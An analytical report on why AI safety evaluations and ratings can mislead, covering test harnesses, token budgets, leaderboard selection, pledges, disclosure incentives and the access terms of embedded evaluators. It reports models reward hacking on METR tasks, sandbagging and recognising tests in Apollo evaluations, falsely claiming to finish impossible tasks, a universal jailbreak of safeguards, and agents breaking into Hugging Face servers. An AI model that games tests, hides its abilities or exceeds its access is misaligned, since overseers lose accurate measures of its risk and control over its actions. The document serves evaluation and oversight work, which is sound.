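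The higher score helps the company here because puzzle-solving is a selling point. If the test measured the ability to break into computers, the lower score would look better. A developer could therefore make its model seem both very capable and fairly safe by using its best harness for commercial benchmarks and a basic one for tests of dangerous abilities. An evaluator can check whether the company used equally good harnesses for both.

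Companies also dispute whether raters are making the right comparison. Mistral, which came last in the July 2026 AI Safety Index, objected that the Index penalizes companies that release their models' weights. It told Axios, for the article *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, that its customers can add the safety controls they need and that open models that anyone can examine are a check on the power of a few companies.

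The objection has some merit, since outsiders can study an open model in ways they cannot study a closed one. But customers' controls do not protect anyone from a person who downloads the model to misuse it. Openness also does not explain why Mistral had not published a full safety framework, a step the Future of Life Institute recommended.

Raters also make framing choices. Axios notes that the Institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risks, and that several of its reviewers share that concern. A reader should allow for this, as with a company's account of itself, though it does not make the grades wrong.

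### The best of many private tests

A company that takes a test repeatedly can wait for a good result before publishing. Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, ranks models by having visitors vote between answers from unnamed models. Singh, Nan and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that a few large developers had privately tested several versions of a model there and could keep the weaker results off the public ranking. The researchers identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4.

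The highest of many scores tends to be too high even if nobody cheats. If 27 versions of a model are equally good, and chance moves each one's rating up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points, the top version will score about 20 points above its true level on average. On the chess-style scale that Arena uses, a 20-point lead means winning about 53 per cent of votes, which can be enough to change a model's rank when the leaders are close.

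Arena replied that any developer was welcome to submit more models, and that one developer choosing to run more tests did not make the system unfair to the others. It also said it made no sense to publish scores for unreleased models, since the public could not try them.

New votes after a model's release gradually remove the part of its lead that came from luck, but not the part that came from fitting the model to voters' tastes. If the 27 versions also differed in how much voters liked them, again with a standard deviation of 10 points, the winner would start about 28 points above the average version and keep about 14 of those points no matter how many people voted. Whether those 14 points reflect a better model depends on what voters like, which might be accurate answers or merely longer and more flattering ones.

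Several of the critics worked at Cohere, which competes on the same ranking, so they also had an interest in the outcome. Their argument about selection does not depend on trusting them, because it follows mathematically if a developer can run many tests and publish only the best result.

Chatbot Arena measures which answers people prefer, but the same problem can arise with safety tests. If a developer tests 27 versions for resistance to misuse and reports the score of the one it releases, a rater needs to know about the other 26 and whether the developer retested the released version after choosing it.

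### Pledges to pause

A company's promises are easy to find and score, but they describe only what it intends to do. In the July Index, the Future of Life Institute based its warning about stated commitments on Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, where it found a gap between leaders' reassuring public statements and how the companies behaved commercially and on legislation.

Promises to stop developing a dangerous model are especially hard to assess, because nobody can see whether a company will keep them until the danger arises. The Index's reviewers criticized four companies for weakening or dropping such pledges. Some of the four had made a pause depend on what their competitors did. For example, under Anthropic's revised safety policy, which took effect in February, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases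 AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

The reasoning behind such a condition is that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones will overtake it and the world will be no safer. This may be correct, but the condition makes the promise much harder to check. An outsider can see whether a company has stopped training a model, but whether it has a "significant lead" depends on competitors' secret projects and on the company's own judgment, at a time when it has strong commercial reasons to continue.

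Anthropic and OpenAI also announced that they supported the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. The Institute points out that, under these statements, a pause would begin only if several well-funded companies in several countries, including China and the United States, stopped at the same time on identical terms that each could verify. It adds that none of the three companies offered to go first or specified what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

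A rater who asked only "Does the company support a pause?" would record three yeses, but a yes to that question is very different from a promise to stop. If a pause needed six companies to agree, and each independently had an even chance of agreeing, all six would agree less than 2 per cent of the time. Real companies would influence one another, so the true figure could be much higher or lower.

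A pledge can also change in substance while its name stays the same. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August 2026 risk report, thezvi observed that Anthropic had narrowed its threshold for new biological weapons. The revised definition covers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise, not other ways it might help. He thought substitution was a reasonable main scenario but worried about considering it alone.

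He no longer takes such thresholds literally. He would expect a company to change or work around a threshold if a model technically crossed it but seemed harmless, and to act on a plainly dangerous model even if it fell short on a technicality. He thought that Anthropic and OpenAI had so far made good decisions about which models to release. On this view, a company may be more or less cautious than its written pledge suggests.

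Commitments are still worth recording, because they give outsiders something to hold a company to. Readers can see that Anthropic changed its position on pausing only because the earlier position was in writing. But a rater who credits a company for a promise in one edition needs to check in the next whether the promise still exists and whether anything has happened that should have triggered it.

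### The penalty for frankness

If evaluators rely on what companies disclose, a frank company supplies evidence that lowers its own marks. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic admitted several things that outsiders would have struggled to discover. One was that its classifiers, the filters it uses to block help with biological weapons, did not run on any traffic from the platforms through which people give feedback on its models from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. These figures don't show how many people asked about weapons.

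Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". As thezvi explains, Anthropic's argument supported a "very low" rating, but the company chose "low" because it was less certain of the argument. A rater who compared only the labels might conclude that Anthropic's models had become more dangerous, when the change was at least partly due to the company being more cautious in its claims.

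thezvi was grateful for the report, though he disputed much of its reasoning. He had expected mistakes at least as bad as those Anthropic described, but had not expected the company to reveal them all, so the report moderately improved his overall view. He made this conditional on Anthropic not having left out the worst.

A company that reports no failures may still have had one. Suppose 60 per cent of developers had a serious safety failure last year, and half of those would admit it. Then 43 per cent of the developers that stay silent also had one. If only one in ten of those with a failure would admit it, the figure rises to 57 per cent. A reader comparing a company that admits a failure with a silent one should therefore treat the silent one as quite possibly having had a failure too, rather than assume it had none.

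In theory, companies gain nothing by hiding their failures if raters treat silence with suspicion, as the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers in 1981. If five companies had 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 failures and none disclosed its figure, a rater would assume the average, 4, for each. The company with 0 would then gain by publishing its record. That would raise the average for the other four to 5, so the company with 2 would gain by publishing too, followed by the companies with 4 and 6. Only the company with 8 would stay silent, and the rater could infer that it had the worst record.

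This chain works only if readers trust the published figures and know that every company has counted its failures. AI evaluators often cannot be sure of either. A company that has never checked whether its filters cover all its traffic has nothing to disclose, and from outside it looks the same as one that checked and didn't publish the result. If companies get lower ratings for admitting failures, they also have a reason not to look for them.

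The evidence that frankness lowers grades is limited so far. Anthropic came first in both the December 2025 and July 2026 editions of the Safety Index, and its best grade in July was for Information Sharing. But the July grades don't reflect the August report, which appeared after reviewers had finished collecting evidence.

Suppose a company's admissions of failures raise its Information Sharing grade by a third of a letter in a later edition, and lower its Current Harms and Risk Assessment grades by a third of a letter each. Because all six domains count equally, its overall score would fall by about 0.05. That loss is small but larger than the 0.03 drop that came with OpenAI's downward arrow in July. A company with the same failures that did not report them would lose no points.

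A company can also be candid about one subject and not about another. Anthropic disclosed the missing filters in the same report that METR criticized for understating the speed of the company's research. Admitting serious mistakes can make a company's other claims more believable, whether or not those claims deserve it.

Raters can reduce the advantage of silence by asking every company the same specific question, such as "Was there any period in the past year when your weapons filters did not cover all traffic?" A company that declines to answer has at least refused publicly. One that answers "we have not checked" has disclosed a weakness that otherwise would not have affected its rating.

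## When the tested model distorts the result

A company can report every test result and still give readers the wrong impression, because the same model can get very different scores on the same test. Scores depend partly on the testers, who decide what tools the model has and when it must stop. The model may also get credit for a task it hasn't solved, or behave differently because it recognises the test.

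### Harness and budget

Evaluators used to judge a model's answers to questions. Many now test agents, whose scores depend more on the harness. A model may finish a task with a harness that saves its progress and retries failed steps, but never finish it with a simpler one. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on the company's cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent tries to break into, when the harness used compaction. Compaction keeps relevant information available during a long task. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 also differ because the harness changed.

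Testers also limit how much a model can do by setting a budget, usually counted in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. OpenAI reports that when the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) raised the budget in its cyber range tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59 per cent. A gain of that size would take an agent from 10 completed steps of a simulated attack to about 16. Performance was still improving at 100 million tokens, so even the higher score was a lower limit on what the models could do.

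A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that agents need thousands of tokens for a task that takes a skilled person one minute, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week's work. One of the Institute's cyber ranges would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens. If testers had stopped every model at 10 million, a reader might have concluded that none could carry out the attack.

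The table gives UK AISI's rough estimates of the longest hacking tasks that models can complete 80 per cent of the time. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person.

| | Budget of 2.5 million tokens | Budget of 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One recent model | 40 minutes | 4 hours |
| The most capable models | 2 hours | 14 hours |

A company might promise stronger safeguards once a model can usually complete hacking tasks that take a person eight hours. Even the best models fall far short of that threshold when tested on the smaller budget, but they have passed it on the larger one.

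The budget also affects how fast AI appears to improve. At 2.5 million tokens, UK AISI had estimated that the length of these tasks doubled every 4.7 months. For models released over the past year, it found the trend was about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens. A trend 60 per cent steeper than a 4.7-month doubling would double task length about every 2.9 months, increasing it about 17-fold in a year instead of sixfold.

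More tokens don't always help. On HealthBench, a test of health care questions, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. UK AISI found that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. A modest token budget may be more realistic if the evaluator is worried about a criminal with little money. But even that criminal can try more than once, and if each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 64 per cent.

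To compare models fairly, testers can give them all the same token budget, but the size of that budget still affects the result because newer models gain more from extra tokens. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, UK AISI's researchers said that removing the limit would make success rates too high for them to calculate reliable task lengths. The tests would need harder tasks as well as larger budgets.

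The results of safeguard tests also depend on the tester's effort and tools. UK AISI's experts built a custom harness to attack GPT-5.5's safeguards and found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI reports in the model's system card that this took six hours of expert work. A tester who spent an hour on simple prompts could have reported that the safeguards held.

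### Reward hacking and the time horizon

In reward hacking, a model gets a high score through a shortcut that doesn't show the ability or behaviour the test is meant to measure. For example, a model asked to write a program might find a file with the expected output and copy it. If nobody notices, the evaluator overestimates how well the model can program.

The effect can be large in METR's time horizon, a well-known measure of AI progress. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the agent has an even chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time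 horizon describes how difficult the tasks are for people. The agent usually works several times faster than a person.

A simple version of the curve is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50 per cent time horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 8 hours and b is 1, the agent has an 89 per cent chance of completing a one-hour task and a 25 per cent chance of completing a 24-hour task. Its 80 per cent time horizon is 2 hours.

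The choice of tasks can change the estimate even if the model stays the same. When METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimates rose by 55 per cent for GPT-5 and 11 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, and fell by 35 and 57 per cent for two versions of GPT-4.

Estimates for the strongest models also depend heavily on the longest tasks. If only five tasks in the set take a person 16 hours or more, and each is run six times, a few successes gained by cheating among those 30 runs could change the estimate a lot. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks.

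METR flags suspicious runs using software, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review those runs and decide whether to change the scores. When METR tested GPT-5.4, its first estimate of the model's time horizon was about 13 hours. OpenAI reports that the estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers disqualified successes that came from reward hacking.

That difference can change a ranking. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 would be slightly ahead of it on the first count and far behind on the second. But the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, so neither ranking is secure.

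In June 2026, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. Its estimate of the model's time horizon depended mainly on how it counted the cheating:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
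| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos when cheating counted as failure. GPT-5.6 Sol would have been far ahead of Opus 4.6 if cheating had counted as success.

A simplified calculation shows why the treatment of cheating matters so much. Suppose a model makes 30 attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It solves nine properly, cheats on nine and fails 12. If b is 1, the time horizon is 16 hours times the ratio of successes to failures.

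| Treatment of the nine cheating attempts | Successes | Failures | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 9 | 21 | 6.9 hours |
| Discard | 9 | 12 | 12 hours |
| Count as success | 18 | 12 | 24 hours |

Each treatment assumes something about how the model would have done without cheating. Counting the nine attempts as failures assumes it would have failed them all, though it may have been able to solve some and taken the shortcut anyway. Counting them as successes assumes it would have solved them all. Discarding them assumes it would have solved the same share of these nine as of the other 21, which is doubtful if models cheat mostly on tasks they find hard. In GPT-5.6 Sol's case, discarding them also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which helps explain why the upper end of the interval is more than five working years.

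Whether to count cheating as failure also depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Doing so makes sense for an employer who needs working software, but less so for an evaluator worried about cyberattacks, because a model that can find and exploit flaws in a test may be able to exploit flaws elsewhere.

Instead of choosing one figure, an evaluator can publish the lowest and highest as a range. Apart from chance error, the time horizon without cheating should lie between them. But if reviewers miss some of the cheating, even the lowest figure may be too high. METR believes that the harness's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so two careful testers could get different ranges for the same model.

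METR considered none of its three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research. METR based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but it depends more on the developer's evidence than a reader might expect of an outside test.

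METR has since changed its tasks again. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the update in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and warned that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

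Longer tasks should help METR measure stronger models. Human judges may also notice a useless answer that an automatic check would accept. But human judging takes time, judges can disagree, and a model may learn to write answers that impress them without being useful.

### Evaluation awareness and sandbagging

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It could lead to sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. If a model could tell that a high score on a dangerous task would delay its release, it might give wrong answers on purpose. The evaluator would then underestimate the danger.

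Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, has tested several OpenAI models for deliberate underperformance. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed on purpose to avoid having capabilities removed. Apollo later gave GPT-5.5 information suggesting that high scores might lead the developer to remove its abilities or block its release. In the main test, the model had a reason to score below 50 per cent but answered 99.6 per cent of the questions correctly. It got every answer right on two other versions of the test.

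Apollo also examined the model's written reasoning and, according to OpenAI, found at least moderate signs in 52 per cent of samples from the main test that the model had recognised a test of its alignment. In some of its reasoning, the model explicitly referred to a "sandbagging/deception eval". The figure was 0 per cent in the comparison samples, which gave the model no motive to underperform, so the model had apparently recognised the test from the information that supplied the motive.

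GPT-5.5's correct answers still show that it had the ability the questions measured, since a model can't get 99.6 per cent right by pretending to know the answers. Evaluation awareness is a bigger problem when a score is low, because the evaluator can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or is hiding it by answering wrongly.

The model's correct answers are also some evidence against sandbagging, even on samples where it showed no clear sign of recognising the test. If the accuracy and awareness figures cover the same samples, the model answered 0.4 per cent of them incorrectly. Even if all those errors were among the 48 per cent of samples without clear signs of awareness, it would have answered 99.2 per cent of that group correctly.

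The weakness in this argument is that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested less often than Opus 4.5 did, but could often distinguish tests from real use even when it said nothing. He expected later models to get better at recognising tests and to mention it less, though he agreed with Anthropic that this was not yet distorting the results much. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) separates a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use from its tendency to do so. An evaluator who only counts remarks about testing would miss that ability.

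When a model recognises a test, passing it is weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would also pass. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is of this kind and would fail any test it didn't recognise. The model then passes 20 tests. The table uses Bayes' theorem to update the 10 per cent estimate, assuming that the model recognises each test independently of the others.

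| Chance that the model recognises each test | Chance that a model of the second kind passes all 20 | Revised chance that the model is of the second kind |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 1 in a million | Almost 0 |
| 90% | 12% | 1.3% |
| 99% | 82% | 8.3% |
| 100% | 100% | 10% |

If the model always recognises a test, the evaluator learns nothing from the 20 passes about how it behaves elsewhere. The evaluator may also learn little if all the tests contain the same clue. Suppose the model has a 50 per cent chance of recognising the clue and, if it does, recognises all 20 tests. A model of the second kind then has a 50 per cent chance of passing them all, so the evaluator's 10 per cent estimate falls only to 5.3 per cent. Twenty tests with different designs would be much more informative than 20 versions of one test.

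A model can recognise a test and still be wrong about how to do well on it. In about 70 per cent of samples from one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, a model that tried to game the evaluation was completely wrong about what the test measured, Forkast reports. Its attempts may therefore have distorted its answers in ways that neither the model nor the evaluator could predict.

Apollo also found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible programming task in 29 per cent of samples, compared with 7 per cent for GPT-5.4. Evaluators can generally learn more from a failure like this than from a pass, since a model adjusting its behaviour to look good would have a reason to avoid failing. The result still doesn't show how often the model makes false claims in ordinary use, where most programming tasks are possible.

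Changes between models are hard to interpret for the same reason. GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model Apollo had tested that did not sandbag on any task of this kind. But it also showed clear signs of evaluation awareness in 22.1 per cent of samples across Apollo's tests, up from 17.3 per cent for an early version of GPT-5.4 and 11.7 per cent for an early version of GPT-5.3 Codex. OpenAI may have made the model less inclined to sandbag, or the model may have become better at recognising when Apollo was testing for it, and the scores are consistent with either explanation.

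Many outside tests do not address this question. For its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR had 10 business days of access and used five tasks to study how the model might speed up AI research. METR did not try to assess the model's alignment, so the evaluation is not evidence that the model behaves well.

In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's visible faults, because this suggested OpenAI would probably also detect more dangerous tendencies. If a later model showed far fewer faults, METR might become more worried, because training could have taught the model to hide them. METR said ordinary pre-release testing could not rule this out, because doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

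## What evaluators are allowed to see and publish

A developer decides how much of its internal systems an evaluator can see, and usually sets conditions on what the evaluator can publish. How much an evaluator can see does not determine how much of it the evaluator can publish.

### Public models, private records and work inside a company

Anyone can test a released model without the developer's agreement and publish everything, and others can repeat the work. If such a test shows that a model will help plan a cyberattack, the finding is valid whether or not the developer agrees with it. But the tester can't examine unreleased models or find out how the company monitors them.

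Testers who get a model before its release usually sign a contract. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company's terms at the time. When a test required it, OpenAI supplied versions with fewer safeguards or let testers read the model's raw reasoning. It also reviewed and approved their publications to protect confidential information and check accuracy. The contract excerpts it published define both the tester's results and the contract's terms as confidential. A tester bound by both clauses would need OpenAI's permission to publish a finding or to tell readers about the contract's terms.

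With non-public records, an evaluator can check a company's public statements against what the company knows. METR could do this with the unredacted sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and it also used private material in its review of Anthropic's February risk report. It is much easier to find a problem in records than to rule one out. If an evaluator reads 3,000 randomly chosen logs of AI agents at work and finds no misconduct, the true rate is probably below 0.1 per cent (the usual 95 per cent limit is about 3 divided by the number of logs). Among a million logs, that still allows for up to 1,000 cases. The calculation doesn't apply if the company chose the 3,000 logs.

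An evaluator embedded in the company can look for records that nobody offered and ask staff what is missing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the final version of a model isn't enough. A model can do serious damage inside the company long before its release, many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, and the model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo's main example is an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development than outsiders usually test. Apollo hoped to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in this conclusion, but a test of a finished model can't show what earlier versions did.

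Evaluators who work inside a company may still have too little time. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face attack. They had six days on site over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. So their report can show what they and the agents found, but it is much weaker evidence that nothing else happened.

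### METR's pilot with four companies

In its February to March 2026 pilot, METR had access to internal models' raw reasoning and private information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company then approved the non-public information METR could disclose, but the companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

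Any company in METR's pilot could have withdrawn for any reason until it approved the release of its information, and METR would not have told the public. If six companies joined such a pilot and the two with the worst monitoring left, the report would describe four reasonably careful companies. It could be entirely accurate, but readers would not know that two had left. METR's four participants stayed, but the terms would have allowed another company to join and leave without the public knowing.

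The companies could also redact or anonymize any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledged was a subjective judgment. It published a summary statement that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. This is useful to readers who want to know only whether METR's conclusions hold, but less useful for other questions, such as whether one company's staff ignore alerts, because METR might have considered a redaction on that subject unimportant.

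METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies influenced its work. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. A careful evaluator might drop such claims anyway, but one who applies that test only to unflattering claims will leave in praise that is just as weakly supported.

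METR stood by its conclusions, which were about AI agents at the four companies in general. A rater would find it harder to rank the companies using the report, because METR deliberately played down the differences between them.

### Deeper access and what reached the public

An evaluator can get better access without more freedom to publish. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could study internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the devices they used stayed in the building.

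OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. METR had better terms on this point in the earlier pilot, even though it worked from outside. The evaluators found the flaws themselves, but they had not verified OpenAI's claim that it had fixed those affecting its safeguards in use.

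METR lists a second risk assessment exercise for August to October 2026. In the same autumn, it studied research speed at Anthropic. Deeper access let METR publish an estimate of the speed-up, with a range, that nobody could have worked out from Anthropic's August report, but Anthropic's redactions make the estimate hard for outsiders to check.

### The embedded assessments of autumn 2026

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire specializes in analysing models' internal workings.

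| Developer and assessor | Timing | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Under way by 15 October | The company's risks, incidents and safety practices |
| Anthropic and SecureBio | Under way by 15 October | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report |
| Anthropic and Faculty | At an early stage in October | Model evaluations, simulated attacks, and whether models behave as intended |
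| OpenAI and Apollo | Four months | Whether models try to undermine the company's control over them, and whether it would notice |
| OpenAI and METR | First phase covers one training run | Bad behaviour during that run, including any that OpenAI's own checks missed |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks from early December | OpenAI's internal tests of model alignment |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Goodfire will publish findings as it works | The internal workings of models during training |

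Anthropic is sorting its evaluators into three tiers, CNA reports. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. The third tier, which includes METR, has similar publication rights and much deeper access. SecureBio is in the first tier, though Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the current review. A published review from SecureBio therefore means something different from one by METR, because Anthropic could have blocked SecureBio's.

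METR's work at OpenAI has a much narrower scope than its work at Anthropic. Under OpenAI's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), METR receives samples from OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR can also question versions of the model saved during the run and read monitoring records. It chooses what to investigate within that run, but the first phase of the work doesn't cover other runs. METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed to an assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

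Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The findings may make OpenAI's models safer without the public learning much from them. Mother Jones considered Goodfire's terms vaguer than those of the other three firms.

The next table compares the three arrangements with the most detailed public terms. "Attestation" here means a formal statement from the developer confirming something an employee told an assessor.

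| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Staff whom OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest people | Researchers whom OpenAI approves, according to Mother Jones |
| Redaction | Narrowly defined categories, including customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence for findings, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information, plus all results on internal-only models |
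| Attestation | No such rule reported | Required before Apollo publishes what staff said, unless it can establish the finding independently | OpenAI's general process for confirming what assessors learn informally |
| Right to disclose limits | Can describe redactions and dispute them in public | Can list questions it could not assess and say when OpenAI refuses an attestation | Will report which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined |

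The details of staff contact at Anthropic come from UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The article also says Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station inspectors permanently inside the largest banks. However, Anthropic chose METR and negotiated what it could examine, which a bank cannot do with its regulator.

Even narrow categories of redaction can remove a lot of evidence. Anthropic's staff could fully explain to METR why a new model learns faster, but if the reason lies in the model's architecture, METR might be unable to publish any of that explanation. Redaction would probably remove much less from an assessment of how the company responds to safety alerts.

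OpenAI's attestation rule matters most for problems that left few records. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that monitoring stopped for a weekend in September. If Apollo finds the gap in the monitoring logs, it can publish the finding. If the logs are outside its agreed scope, it needs OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it can't report what the engineer said. The rule prevents an assessor from publishing an employee's mistake as fact, but it also lets the company block publication of true statements that the available records can't confirm.

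UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it just because it is unfavourable. Apollo will have trouble enforcing that promise, since it would need to see the information to judge whether OpenAI's stated reason was the real one.

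*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce expects to work with at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about such models. This restriction may matter more than ordinary redaction, because if OpenAI's tests catch deception in released models but miss it in the internal one, the public report could include only the favorable result. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, and Transluce can also bring it disputes about access or redactions, so somebody outside OpenAI's management can check whether the public version is misleading.

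### The dispute over employee-like access

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems, matching a commitment by Anthropic. Many researchers thought the November terms fell far short of this. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In a footnote that Mother Jones quotes, OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. METR had recommended access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

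In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argued that talking to staff matters because it reveals what an evaluator has overlooked. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so the employee cannot raise a concern with Apollo in confidence.

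Researchers at Nightingale also thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo may be able to use training records and the rewards a model received to judge whether a particular run encouraged bad behaviour, but it would need much broader access to establish that no model has ever tried to undermine OpenAI's controls during internal use.

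OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no standards yet and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to staff not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that mattered most for checking important safety claims. Her point has some merit, because an evaluator with a specific question may learn more from complete records of one training run than from a year of Slack messages. But OpenAI chose which claims to include, and employee-like access would let evaluators find questions the company had not thought of or did not want to ask.

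Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, welcomed the agreements and considered all four assessors credible, but did not think the agreements fulfilled Altman's promise. He noted that OpenAI had not mentioned the promise and had presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on independent assessment that six companies signed in September. He thought the programme plausibly met the Accord's terms, and he hoped the pilots would lead to the fuller access Altman had described.

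Mother Jones criticised the terms, arguing that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI so much control. It too has an interest, and discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI for copyright infringement. Its description of the terms largely matches the assessors' descriptions. Apollo Research had argued in September that meaningful testing needed access equivalent to an employee's, but then accepted less. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes the right to explain the conditions and limits of Apollo's work as an essential part of the pilot.

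### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

Tomek Korbak, one of the strongest critics of the November terms, called the promise of employee-like access an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. The company had dismissed him and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, the week before they published an open letter on 8 October. Two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

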